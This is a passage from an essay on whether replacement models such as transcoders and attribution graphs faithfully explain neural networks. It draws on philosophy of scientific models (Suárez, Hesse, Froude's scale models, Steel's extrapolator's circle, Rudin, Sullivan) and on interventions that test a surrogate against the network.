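A sparse autoencoder, a similar model that reconstructs the MLP's output from that same output instead of from the layer's input, did worse, at 0.465. The transcoder kept its advantage when the researchers changed the number of active features and how they were selected. Having to predict the output from the input therefore seems to push a surrogate towards the network's own units.

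The test favoured the transcoder in some ways, because the model's neurons were already sparse and mostly easy to interpret. But the transcoder was trained on a small model with a narrow subject, and larger transcoders trained on more varied text might recover more. We can't infer from this result what similarity to expect in Claude or Gemma, but it does show that a transcoder can have an error of 1% and still be substantially wrong about the units.

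### How many experiments a claim needs

Even a good experiment on the original network rules out only some of the alternatives. He and colleagues work out how many experiments are needed to establish a given claim about a mechanism. They consider all the mechanisms for which the claim would be false, and find the one that is hardest to tell apart from the real network using the permitted experiments. Let $D^*$ be the average evidence per experiment against that alternative, measured as a KL divergence, when the researcher chooses the best mix of experiments. If the chance of wrongly accepting the claim must be at most $\alpha$, the average number of experiments needed is at least

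$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $D^*=0.03$, this is about 100 experiments. If $D^*=0$, some alternative would produce exactly the same data, so no number of experiments is enough.

The method works in practice for narrow claims. He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and established 220 of them. A typical claim is that some group of at most three attention heads carries the answer to a certain kind of question. To establish it, researchers must find one such group and show that copying its activations changes the answer often enough, but they do not have to explain what each head does.

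Researchers could use the same method to test a prediction from an attribution graph, such as the earlier one about the acronyms of invented organisations. It is much harder to show that the network goes through the steps in the graph. Researchers would first have to say which other mechanisms count as different, and then find experiments that rule out every one of them. One cut between the layers is enough to distinguish the lookup table from the two-step circuit, but only because the researchers built the network and knew where to cut.

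## What justifies a step from a model to its target

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so a researcher has to translate part of it into a prediction about the network before running any experiment. If weakening one feature in the graph would weaken another, the researcher must decide which change to the network counts as weakening the first feature and which result would count as weakening the second. Philosophers of science call this surrogative reasoning, a term Chris Swoyer introduced in 1991 for drawing conclusions about a system from a model built to represent it. El Skaf, Felline and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogative reasoning in the sciences*, write that nobody has settled when such an inference is valid, but the main accounts still provide useful requirements for making one.

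### Shared structure

Swoyer argues that we can reason about the target through the model when the two share a structure. A slide rule, for example, multiplies numbers by adding lengths. The length for a number $a$ is proportional to $\log a$, so laying the lengths for 2 and 3 end to end (0.301 and 0.477) gives 0.778, the length for 6. This works because logarithms turn products into sums. The same scales don't help us add 2 and 3, so a shared structure supports conclusions only about the operations it preserves.

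Let $\varphi$ translate states of the target into states of the model, let $T$ be a process in the target, and let $M$ be the matching process in the model. The structure is preserved if

$$\varphi(T(x)) = M(\varphi(x))$$

Translating the target's state with $\varphi$ and then running the model must give the same result as running the target first and then translating. Anyone relying on shared structure therefore has to specify $\varphi$ and show that this equality holds for the process in question. A claim about what would happen if a network's internal state were different requires the equality to hold for altered states $x$ too, which is why perturbation tests matter.

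The equation is almost worthless if researchers can choose the translation $\varphi$ after seeing the results. Suppose a network's internal state is different on each of 16 inputs. Someone could pair each state with the state of any other program on the same input, and the equation would hold for all 16. The translation has to be simple, and researchers have to choose it before testing it on new cases.

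### Correct inferences with false conclusions

In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez (2004) argues that shared structure cannot be what makes one thing a model of another. If a drawing has the same structure as a bridge, the bridge has the same structure as the drawing, yet the bridge is not a model of the drawing. A model can also misrepresent its target, in which case their structures differ.

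Suárez sets two conditions for a model to represent a target. People must use the model in a way that directs a competent, informed user to the target, and the model must allow such a user to draw specific conclusions about the target. If two pens on a sheet of paper stand for ships on the sea, we can infer that the ships might collide. We are also free to let the paper stand for the ships and the pens for the sea, but that arrangement is less informative because it doesn't allow this inference.

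These conditions don't require the conclusions to be true. In Suárez's example, a photograph of Suárez waving a Union Jack at a royal parade could lead an informed viewer to reason correctly to the false conclusion that Suárez is British. *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* (Contessa, 2007) similarly separates valid inferences from sound ones. A researcher can read an attribution graph exactly as its designers intended and still reach a false conclusion about the network, and following the method properly is not itself evidence that the conclusion is true.

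Suárez also defines a true representation as one that licenses no false conclusions. By this standard, a replacement model could be accurate if people use it only to infer the likely next word, but inaccurate if they also use it to infer the intermediate steps. Its developers should therefore say which conclusions they intend it to support.

Suárez deliberately gives no general explanation of why inferences from a model to its target work. Contessa complained that this makes them as mysterious as soothsaying. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, held that a model's usefulness would be a mystery without some similarity to the target. Zamora Bonilla (2025), in *Models, representation, and idealization*, defends the inferential view by arguing that the claim that a model works begins as a conjecture, which we test by checking the model's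 predictions against the target. The justification also has to cover how people describe the target in the model's terms and how they interpret the model's results as claims about the target.

That describes well how we come to trust a tested emulator. It helps less with a prompt or an intervention that nobody has tried, because we then need a reason to expect past success to continue. The obvious candidate is some similarity between the model and its target.

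### Hesse's three kinds of analogy

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed sorting a model's properties by how they compare with the target's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a wooden scale model of an aeroplane. The ratio of wing length to tail length is a positive analogy, because it is the same in both. The wood is a negative analogy, because the real aeroplane is made of something else. A property is a neutral analogy if nobody yet knows whether the target shares it.

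New knowledge comes from the neutral analogies. For a transcoder, the positive analogies include taking the same input as the MLP and producing nearly the same output. Its greater width and small number of active units are negative analogies. Researchers usually want to know whether its features correspond to anything the MLP computes, which is a neutral analogy.

Hesse required a causal connection between the known similarities of a model and its target (the positive analogies) and the property to be inferred. In the analogy between sound and light, the wave motion of sound explains its reflection, so the reflection of light is some reason to think that light is a wave too. A long list of positive analogies is not enough on its own to settle whether the model and target share a further property (a neutral analogy). Two houses may have the same floor plan, paint and front door, but this is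 little evidence that they have the same wiring.

El Skaf and colleagues object that this is too strict, because some successful analogies depend on statistical similarities or on equations of the same form. For example, physicists guessed that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance, as gravity does. Even these analogies need some reason to think the known similarity is relevant to the unknown one. When we infer a network's internal steps from a replacement model, matching responses to internal changes give us a better reason than matching outputs do.

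### A key for translating the model's properties

Often the model doesn't have the property that its user wants to ascribe to the target. In Nguyen and Frigg's DEKI account (*Scientific Representation*, 2022), the model stands for a target (denotation), and the way it is used picks out some of its properties as relevant (exemplification), as a paint sample in a shop draws attention to its colour but not its weight. A key then converts those properties into others (keying up), which the user ascribes to the target (imputation). The account covers what a model represents as true of the target, which may be false.

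Flow around a scale model shows where a key can come from. For a fluid that barely compresses, engineers can measure lengths in units of the object's length $L$, speeds in units of the flow's speed $v$, and times and pressures to match. The equation of motion becomes

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \frac{1}{Re}\nabla^2 u, \qquad Re = \frac{vL}{\nu}$$

where $u$ is the velocity, $p$ is the pressure and $\nu$ measures the fluid's viscosity. The only number left is the Reynolds number, $Re$. Two objects of the same shape therefore have the same flow in these units if their Reynolds numbers agree. A one-tenth model in the same fluid has a tenth of the length, so the fluid must move ten times as fast.

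| Quantity | Value for the model, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Shape of the flow | The same |
| Drag force | The same, since pressures are 100 times larger but act on 1/100 of the area |
| Pressure differences | 100 times larger |
| Time for the fluid to pass the object | 1/100 |
| Power needed to overcome drag | 10 times larger |

An engineer who multiplied every measurement by ten would get all of these wrong. The key also has a limited range. To match a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the air would have to pass the model at 300, close to the speed of sound. Air compresses considerably at that speed, so the equation no longer applies.

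Ships are harder because they also make waves. The model's waves match the ship's only if speed scales with the square root of length, so a one-tenth-scale model should move at about 0.32 times the ship's speed. Matching the Reynolds number in the same water requires ten times the ship's speed, so no scale model in that water can match both.

William Froude, a nineteenth-century British engineer, dealt with this by splitting the resistance into friction and wave-making, as Nguyen and Frigg recount. Froude dragged planks with different surfaces through a tank and derived a formula for friction:

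$$R_F = f\,S\,V^{1.825}$$

where $S$ is the wetted area, $V$ is the speed, and $f$ depends on the surface's roughness and the ship's length. Subtracting this friction from the model's total resistance leaves the wave-making part. At speeds that produce matching waves, this part grows in proportion to the weight of water that the vessel displaces.

Suppose a 1:100 model moving at 1 metre per second meets 0.5 newtons of resistance, of which 0.3 is friction according to the formula and 0.2 comes from making waves. The ship displaces a million times as much water, so its wave-making resistance at 10 metres per second is a million times greater, or 200,000 newtons. Multiplying the model's 0.2 newtons by the scale of 100 would give only 20. Friction needs a separate calculation because it grows by a different factor. The wetted area grows 10,000 times and $V^{1.825}$ about 67 times, so if $f$ stayed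 the same, friction would grow about 670,000 times, to about 200,000 newtons. Multiplying it by a million, as for wave-making resistance, would overestimate it by half.

*Scale effects and full scale ship hydrodynamics* (Terziev et al., 2022) distinguishes these scale effects, which arise because the ratios between forces differ between the model and the ship, from errors in the model's construction and differences in measurement. Even a perfectly built and measured model would give a wrong answer if its results were converted to full scale with the wrong key.

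Nguyen and Frigg leave each science to work out its own keys. They require model users to know that they need a key and not to assume that the target is just like the model. Froude could meet this requirement without measuring the finished ship because he drew his key from experiments on planks, observations of waves and a theory of why the results would transfer.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists rarely have equations from which to derive a key. They test a substance on rats to find out whether it causes cancer in people, because exposing people to it would be unethical. But rats and people differ in many ways that could affect the result. To know that rats resemble people in the relevant ways, researchers seem to need to know how the substance acts in people, which would make the rat test unnecessary. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks used this argument against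 relying on animal experiments. Daniel Steel called the problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

Assuming that a model and its target are alike until someone finds a difference does not justify an inference from one to the other. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, that this rule would make an inference easier to justify the less anyone knew about the two systems.

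Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps of the mechanism in the animal, then compare animal and human only at the steps where an important difference is likely. They can skip an earlier step if any important difference there would have to show up at a later step that they do check.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds. It causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice, and people exposed to it have a higher risk of cancer. All three species metabolize it similarly in the first phase. In the second phase, mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and people do not. In rat liver, the resulting compound binds to guanine, one of the four DNA bases, and produces a characteristic mutation. Human cells in a dish showed the same mutation. Researchers could therefore establish, without causing cancer in anyone, that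 the rat is a better model than the mouse.

The rats were needed even with the evidence from human cells, because the cells could not show whether the mutations lead to tumours in a living body. The rats supplied that evidence. Partial knowledge of the target was therefore enough to support the choice of model without making the model unnecessary.

A more serious objection is that researchers need to know beforehand which steps to compare. They know from many other substances that metabolism often differs between species, but without such a record they might compare the wrong steps. Comparing only a later step also fails if an earlier difference can affect the outcome by another route. Trott accepts the method as a good description of how biologists reason but questions how reliably it works beyond cases like aflatoxin. Another weakness is that part of the comparison between rats and people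 is between cells in living rats and human cells in a dish.

An intervention can also change the mechanism researchers have compared. Steel describes an irrigation project that allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year. At first the project helped both landowners and labourers. But two crops required faster harvests, so landowners began renting machines, and poorer villagers lost wages. The project changed the village's economy enough that a previously accurate account of it would have become wrong.

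*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares this method with generalising from past successes, reasoning from common ancestry, and checking whether several different models agree. It concludes that a method is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the model and target have similar mechanisms.

### The replacement model as a model organism

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares the replacement model of a neural network to a model organism. In both cases, researchers study a manageable substitute and assume that it resembles the original, an assumption the paper calls "often questioned and seldom tested". Šekrst and Geld argue that checking whether the outputs match is not a sufficient test.

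Inferring from a transcoder to an MLP is harder in one respect than inferring from rats to people. Rats and people inherited much of their biochemistry from common ancestors, so biologists have some reason to expect similar mechanisms before they look for them. A transcoder and an MLP have no such shared history. Training gives us reason to expect similar outputs from them, but much less reason to expect similar steps than we have with two related animals.

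Researchers studying networks can test their conclusions much more directly than toxicologists can test conclusions about human cancer, because they can record every activation in the network, change any of them and repeat the experiment thousands of times. Šekrst and Geld give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The replacement model's graph included a feature for Texas. When researchers replaced it with one for California, the original network answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

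This makes the extrapolator's circle less of a problem, but it also raises the question of why anyone needs the surrogate. One reason is that there are too many possible experiments to run them all. A transcoder with a million features has about 500 billion pairs of features that might interact, whereas a graph with 50 features has only 1,225. The surrogate is useful for choosing experiments, even if only the network can confirm the results. However, researchers who choose experiments this way may never test a mechanism that the surrogate's features do not capture.

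The justification becomes more circular again when the experiment cannot be run, as with prompts nobody has written yet. Further training poses a problem like that of the irrigation project, because training a network to suppress a feature may change the network so much that the old transcoder no longer describes it.

Comparative process tracing suits a transformer in some ways. Layers pass information to later layers only through the residual stream, so at a given layer, the residual streams at all token positions together contain every earlier difference that can still affect the output. In an animal, a difference may reach the outcome by a route that researchers haven't compared. Researchers could alter the same state in both models and compare the residual streams just after the layers where a difference is most likely, such as layers with large error nodes and layers where a cross-layer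 transcoder may have merged several steps.

However, a match between the later steps of a replacement model and those of a neural network would support less than a similar match does in toxicology. A toxicologist asking whether aflatoxin causes cancer can ignore earlier differences that don't affect the later steps, but those differences matter to someone asking how a network reached its answer, because that question is about the earlier steps too.

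### Finding a feature's counterpart in the network

Toxicologists can look for the same compound and the same mutation in rats and people, because both can be described chemically without reference to either species. Transcoder features have no agreed counterparts in the original network, so it is unclear what the key should translate them into.

Part of the problem is that a transcoder usually has many more features than its output has dimensions. Suppose the output has two dimensions, and three features have the decoder vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$. The output $(1,1)$ could come from the first two features, each with activation 1, or from the third alone, with activation of about 1.41. A penalty on total activation favours the third, regardless of how the MLP produced that output. We cannot tell from the output which description matches the MLP's computation.

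Interventions also do not settle whether the network has a unit or mechanism corresponding to a feature. To suppress a feature, researchers subtract a multiple of its decoder vector from the network's activations. The result shows how later layers respond to a change in that direction, and it would be the same whether or not the network had such a unit or mechanism. Šekrst and Geld accept that the California experiment is evidence about the original network, because that network produced the answer. But they argue that the experiment only reduces the problem, because the altered features still belong to the transcoder.

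The feature's label is also uncertain. Šekrst and Geld ask what we should conclude if an internal state is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It might represent Texas, just those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. The change to "Sacramento" favours the Texas interpretation, because it suggests that the network uses this internal state to look up a capital. For many other features, researchers have only a list of texts on which they are active.

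It is also uncertain how the key should convert amounts. Froude could calculate the factor by which to multiply the model's wave-making resistance, but Ameisen and colleagues had no such formula for the strength of their interventions. Their surrogate predicted the direction of changes better than their size.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by limiting their conclusions to what the replacement model and the network share. For example, they can say that the network's residual stream contains a certain direction, and that replacing it with another changes the answer as predicted, rather than that the network contains a Texas feature. They can also use features that closely match single neurons, because each has a clear counterpart in the network to examine. Neither approach provides a key for translating the remaining features into properties of the network.

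To develop a rule for inferring from a transcoder to its network, researchers could follow Froude, who began with planks because he could measure their behaviour fully. They could start with small networks whose mechanisms are known, work out how transcoder features relate to the true units in some of them, and check whether the same rule holds in others. The early evidence is mixed, since the transcoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a network with known units recovered many of them only roughly. Even if a rule worked well on small networks, researchers would need a reason to expect it to hold in large ones, and nobody has found a counterpart to the Reynolds number for judging when two networks are alike in the relevant way.

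## Whether explaining the replacement explains the network

People can disagree about whether an attribution graph explains a network, even if the graph makes many correct predictions about it. Some computer scientists and philosophers hold that a surrogate cannot explain a target that works differently. Others point out that scientists routinely explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law and a small adding program help show where these positions differ.

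The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with $R$ a constant. It treats the molecules as if they did not interact, although they do. Physicists can correct for the interactions by adding terms:

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B'P + C'P^2 + \dots$$

For carbon dioxide at room temperature, $B'$ is about $-0.005$ per atmosphere. The first correction is therefore 0.5% at atmospheric pressure but 25% at 50 atmospheres. The law also cannot explain why the gas condenses into a liquid, because condensation depends on the attraction between molecules.

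A surrogate for the adding program can give the right output for every input and still get the intermediate steps wrong. The program takes three numbers, computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$. The surrogate computes $b+c$ and then adds $a$. It correctly predicts the effect of changing any of the three numbers, even though the program never computes $b+c$.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

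In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". A surrogate that was completely faithful to the original would be the same model, so nobody would need the original. Any other surrogate is inaccurate somewhere, and its users often can't tell where. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong 10% of the time.

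Rudin also objects that a surrogate can make almost the same predictions as the original from different information. Suppose a classifier labels people high-risk if they have at least three previous arrests, and ignores race. Of 100 people, half belong to racial group A and half to group B, and 45 people in A and 5 in B have at least three arrests. The rule "high-risk if in group A" then agrees with the classifier on 90 people. If everyone in A and nobody in B had at least three arrests, the rule would agree on all 100, even though the classifier would still be using arrests and not race.

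The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The surrogate depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks this was a mistake, because COMPAS may be related to race only through age and criminal history, which are themselves related to race. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

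Rudin recommends using a model that people can read in the first place. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results helped more than switching algorithms, because the team could find and correct problems in the data.

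This remedy isn't available for a large language model, because nobody has a readable model that can do the same tasks. Researchers have trained networks with more readable parts, such as the small sparse transformer that Korznikov and colleagues built. But Barez and colleagues expect after-the-fact explanation to remain important in the medium term, because deployed systems still use conventional dense designs.

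In her argument about imperfect fidelity, Rudin also treats an incomplete explanation as a wrong one. The statement "The classifier used the number of arrests" is true, even though it leaves out the threshold of three. A short statement about a network can likewise be correct without reproducing the whole network. The rule about group A is still wrong, because it misstates what the classifier uses.

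Rudin's two arguments lead to different conclusions about the adding program. Its surrogate has perfect fidelity, so by the argument about fidelity we could use the surrogate and discard the program. But the surrogate does not perform the program's calculations, so by Rudin's other argument it does not explain them. The ideal gas law is inaccurate under some conditions, but physicists know roughly which ones, so they avoid the danger that concerns Rudin most.

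### Requiring the parts to correspond

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model in neuroscience must do more than match behaviour to explain it. The model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts or activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Craver also distinguishes how-possibly models, which show how something might work, from how-actually models, which show how it does work.

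For example, in 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve. One of them makes the flow of sodium proportional to $m^3h$, as if three particles of one kind and one of another all had to be in position before sodium could pass. The equations predicted the pulse's shape and speed well, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this success was no evidence for the particles, so what they had was a how-possibly model of the way sodium gets through.

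The surrogate for the adding program is also a how-possibly model. It shows one way to add three numbers, but its intermediate sum corresponds to nothing in the program. The ideal gas law is a better explanation if we include the theory behind it, which attributes pressure to molecules hitting the walls of the container. The molecules and collisions are real, even though the theory leaves out the attraction between molecules. Someone who shares Kaplan and Craver's view can therefore accept the explanation of the gas and reject the explanation of the program.

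Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations that turn its inputs into outputs. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, adds that a valid mechanistic explanation must refer to real entities within the model. An explanation that relies on a transcoder feature with no counterpart in the network would therefore not be valid.

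They formally define an explanation as explanatorily faithful over some data to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer, $s_i$, closely match the network's activations, $x_i$. The adding surrogate falls short of this definition, because on the input $(1,2,3)$ its intermediate sum is 5 and the program's is 3.

But the definition is too easy to satisfy. A local replacement model includes error terms that make it match the network at every layer on its own prompt, even if its transcoders are useless. Researchers could prevent this by removing the error terms and testing on a wide range of prompts. Even then, the cross-layer transcoder that turned a two-step circuit into a lookup table would pass, because it reproduced the outputs of both layers on every possible input. To exclude it, the definition would also have to cover what happens after someone changes an activation.

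It is also unclear whether a network has a single correct explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does. Barez and colleagues treat the question as open, because researchers can describe the same circuit by how attention moves information or by a simplified form of its matrices, and the choice depends partly on what they care about. Some descriptions are still wrong, however. A program that computes $a+b$ can be described accurately at different levels of detail, but "it computes $b+c$" is false at any level.

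### Surrogates as idealisations

An idealisation is a deliberate distortion in a model or theory. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Tube map, which straightens tunnels that bend. The ideal gas law is another idealisation. As Sullivan recounts, the philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that LIME and similar methods produce idealised models of black boxes. The surrogates are simpler than the originals, indicate which features make a difference, and focus on one causal pattern of interest. If we can understand a gas through a law that ignores some of what its molecules do, we can presumably understand a classifier through a linear model that ignores some of its calculations.

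The comparison holds only if the distortion is harmless. Sullivan uses the philosopher Michael Strevens's account, in which an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the thing we want to explain. Interactions between gas molecules meet this condition at low pressure. Physicists can check this by adding the correction terms and seeing that the prediction barely changes.

By this standard, the adding surrogate is acceptable for explaining why 1, 2 and 3 give 6, because it gets only the order of addition wrong, and the order doesn't affect the total. It is not acceptable for predicting what would happen if a fault added 10 to the stored value of $a$ after the first addition. The program has already used $a$ by then, so its total would stay the same. The surrogate adds $a$ last, so someone relying on it would wrongly expect the total to rise by 10.

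Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. In 2021 RIVM, the national health institute, reduced computation by modelling nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. The modellers later removed this simplification because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The 5-kilometre limit affected the answer to the question people were using the model to study.

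Sullivan objects that Fleisher's argument describes what LIME aims to do without establishing that it succeeds. LIME is sensitive to its choice of samples, which is a reason to doubt that it reliably identifies what makes the difference. Calling a surrogate an idealisation does not justify its errors, since the nitrogen model was also an idealisation.

### Sullivan's steps for judging an idealisation

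Sullivan proposes a series of questions for telling a legitimate idealisation from a deceptive explanation. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an attribution graph of a refusal.

| Step | What researchers have to settle | For the graph of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What people will use the explanation for, and what they need to know about the target | Which internal steps led the network to refuse |
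| Idealisation practice | How the method distorts the target, and why this suits the purpose | Sparse features replace the MLPs, and attention stays fixed |
| Ideals | What standard a distortion has to meet | No distortion may change the steps in question |
| Rules | What test would establish that the surrogate meets the standard | Matching changes to the graph and the network have matching effects |
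| User-facing explanation | Whether users understand the purpose and limits of the explanation | Readers know which steps researchers have tested |

An idealisation can fail because one of its steps fails or because the steps do not fit together. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant which changes would lead to a loan. This advice can leave out the applicant's race, since nobody can change it, even if race was the main reason for the rejection. The omission is acceptable in practical advice but deceptive in an explanation of the decision.

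The rules are the part of the framework that researchers can test. Let $b$ be the black box and $e$ the surrogate. Sullivan's map rule requires the same output for every input:

$$b(x) = e(x)\quad\text{for all }x$$

The elimination rule is about the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. Removing any set $Y$ of them from the full set of features $X$ must leave the black box's decision unchanged:

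$$b(X - Y) = b(X)$$

Either rule also has a weaker version, which requires only that it hold with a probability above some threshold.

The rule about group A shows why elimination is needed. The version that agreed with the classifier on all 100 people passes the map rule for that population. But it fails elimination because it treats as irrelevant the number of arrests, which the classifier needs to reach its decisions. Sullivan knows of no experimental test that captures elimination. Existing methods have trouble even with the map rule, since the best one in a comparison Sullivan cites agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time.

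Neither rule detects a wrong intermediate step. The adding surrogate gives the right total for every input and does not treat any of the three numbers as irrelevant, so it passes both. Sullivan developed these rules for surrogates that indicate which inputs matter, but the framework leaves researchers free to choose others. For an attribution graph, they could require that

$$b_{i}(x) = e_{\varphi(i)}(x)$$

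for every input $x$ and every internal change $i$ in a stated set. Here $b_i$ is the network after the change, and $\varphi(i)$ is the corresponding change to the surrogate. Real replacement models would need the weaker, probabilistic version, since their predictions are never exact.

### Understanding without explanation

*Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, by Páez, defends surrogates without claiming that they accurately describe the target's inner workings. Páez compares the simplest ones, such as short decision trees, to toy models in science, which are so simplified that nobody takes them literally. In one example, researchers extracted a decision tree from a black box that classifies patients by their risk of diabetes. The tree shows a patient that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking affects the classification. Páez holds that patients understand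 the black box if they can use it and work out what it would do in other circumstances.

Páez does not think such trees qualify as idealisations in Strevens's sense. Those idealisations have to identify the factors that make the difference, whereas several equally accurate trees may use different features. The trees also differ from simplifications that scientists use only until computers improve, because a tree with all the missing detail restored would be as unreadable as the original model.

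The adding surrogate fits this account well. Someone who learned the surrogate would know what the program does and could predict every output, without knowing how the program works. Páez accepts this limit, saying that toy surrogates provide understanding only of how inputs map to outputs, not of the algorithm. But the main claim of an attribution graph is about the algorithm, so Páez's defence does not cover that claim. Fleisher's defence of LIME doesn't cover it either, because LIME shows which inputs mattered but not what the network did with them.

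Páez's standard also requires more than correct predictions for an existing population. The rule about group A predicts every decision in a population where only people in A have three arrests, but it gives the wrong answer about what would happen if someone in A had only one. A person who relied on the rule would fail Páez's test for understanding, which includes reasoning correctly about changes. A surrogate therefore has to be right about the effects of any changes its users care about. For an attribution graph, those include changes to the network's internal state.

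Another way to judge a surrogate is by the evidence connecting it to its target. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge recounts Sullivan's 2019 argument that how much we can understand through a model is limited by what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, not by the model's complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence for the connection between the model and the phenomenon. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that an opaque model with a strong link gives us at most some grasp of a subject as a whole. Boge agrees with them that this is much weaker than the understanding an explanation gives.

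A replacement model has the opposite problem, in that people can read it but the evidence connecting its features to the network is often weak. If we treat the network as the phenomenon being modeled, Sullivan's argument implies that making the transcoder more readable will not help us understand the network until experiments establish that link.

Boge distinguishes between the proximate and ultimate aims of explaining a black box. The proximate aim is to make some aspect of the model understandable, while the ultimate aim depends on the setting. At one conference, a speaker asked the audience to imagine needing cancer surgery and choosing between a human surgeon whose patients had a 15% chance of dying and a robot whose patients had a 2% chance, but with no explanation of how the robot worked. All but one person chose the human. Boge argues that the ultimate aim of explaining the robot would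 be to save lives by getting patients to consent to the more reliable method.

A false but convincing explanation might persuade just as many patients, so achieving the ultimate aim is not evidence that the explanation is true. Whether the aim requires a true explanation depends on the setting. When a company rejects a job applicant, the ultimate aim may be to decide who is responsible, and a false explanation could lead people to blame the wrong person. Boge holds that in science the ultimate aim is to understand the world, not the model. If an explanation of a protein-predicting network suggests a new pattern in proteins, biologists can look for that pattern in the proteins themselves, and it could turn out to be real even if the network never used it.

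### Missing parts and wrong parts in an attribution graph

The error nodes in an attribution graph partly answer Rudin's argument about fidelity, because they show where the transcoders failed to reproduce the network's MLP outputs. But the argument still partly applies, because the local replacement model is exact only because researchers added what the transcoders missed, which nobody can interpret.

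An error node also differs from the omission in the ideal gas law. Physicists leave out interactions between molecules at low pressure because they have established that these hardly matter there. An error node contains whatever the transcoder failed to capture, however important it may be. To treat this as a legitimate idealisation, researchers would need to show that the error nodes make little difference to the conclusion. They could not show this for the scrambled request for password-stealing software, with its many error nodes.

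The graph does not show when a transcoder produces the right output by the wrong mechanism, because error nodes record only differences in output. If one MLP layer carried out both additions in the adding program, a transcoder that added the numbers in the wrong order would produce the same output, and the error node would be zero. A reader who checked only the error nodes would correctly conclude that nothing was missing, but might wrongly conclude that the steps were right too.

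Researchers need to know whether a readable proxy has learned the network's mechanisms or only reproduces its behaviour, because a proxy may contain features and circuits that do not exist in the original. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem and list it among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability. They expect it to become more critical as researchers rely more on proxies. One solution they suggest is to test proxies with interchange interventions, in which researchers copy an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another.

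Researchers can run the adding program on $(1,2,3)$ and on $(10,20,30)$, then copy the intermediate sum from the second run into the first. The program now adds 30 and 3 and returns 33. The surrogate adds the last two numbers first, so the same swap replaces its 5 with 50, and it adds 50 and 1 and returns 51. This single swap reveals a difference that no ordinary input could. Researchers can also train the surrogate on these swaps, penalising it whenever it responds differently from the network.

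Šekrst and Geld describe an attribution graph as a hypothesis that becomes a finding only once researchers intervene on the network. In Craver's terms, the graph begins as a how-possibly model. Each time one of its steps passes a test it could have failed, researchers have more reason to think the graph shows how the network actually works.

Even if the steps are right, their labels may explain less than they seem to. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an internal state from describing what it does. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how a network gets from Dallas to Austin. Similarly, labelling a feature by the texts that activate it identifies the feature without establishing what it contributes to the answer.

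### Disagreements about facts and about a word

We can check whether a disagreement is about the word "explain" by stating each side's claims without it. Both sides could agree that the adding surrogate gives the right totals, that it correctly predicts the effects of changing the inputs, and that the program never computes $b+c$. Kaplan and Craver's requirement implies that the surrogate does not explain the program. Páez would say that it helps us understand the program, but also accepts that toy models do not explain if explanations have to be true. No experiment could settle the remaining disagreement, because both sides would expect the same result from any experiment.

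Rudin proposes that we stop calling surrogates explanations, and this choice of word has practical consequences. A judge who hears that a model labelled someone high-risk "because they are black" will probably think the model actually based the label on race. Saying that "black defendants more often receive high scores" would be less misleading.

Other disagreements are about facts. Someone with full access to COMPAS could check whether its scores depend on race once age and criminal history are held fixed. Researchers can also compare readable models with black boxes on a given task, or measure how much an error node matters to an output. Nobody yet knows whether large networks have a structure that people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks that have learned to generalise do have one, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic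 interpretability can succeed only if the principle is true. If it is false for some behaviour, even the best readable graph of that behaviour will leave out or distort something important.

Whether a network has one correct explanation is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of wording. If two descriptions predict different results for some internal change, researchers can make the change and see which is right. If their predictions match for every possible change, it is hard to say what fact about the network would make one right and the other wrong.

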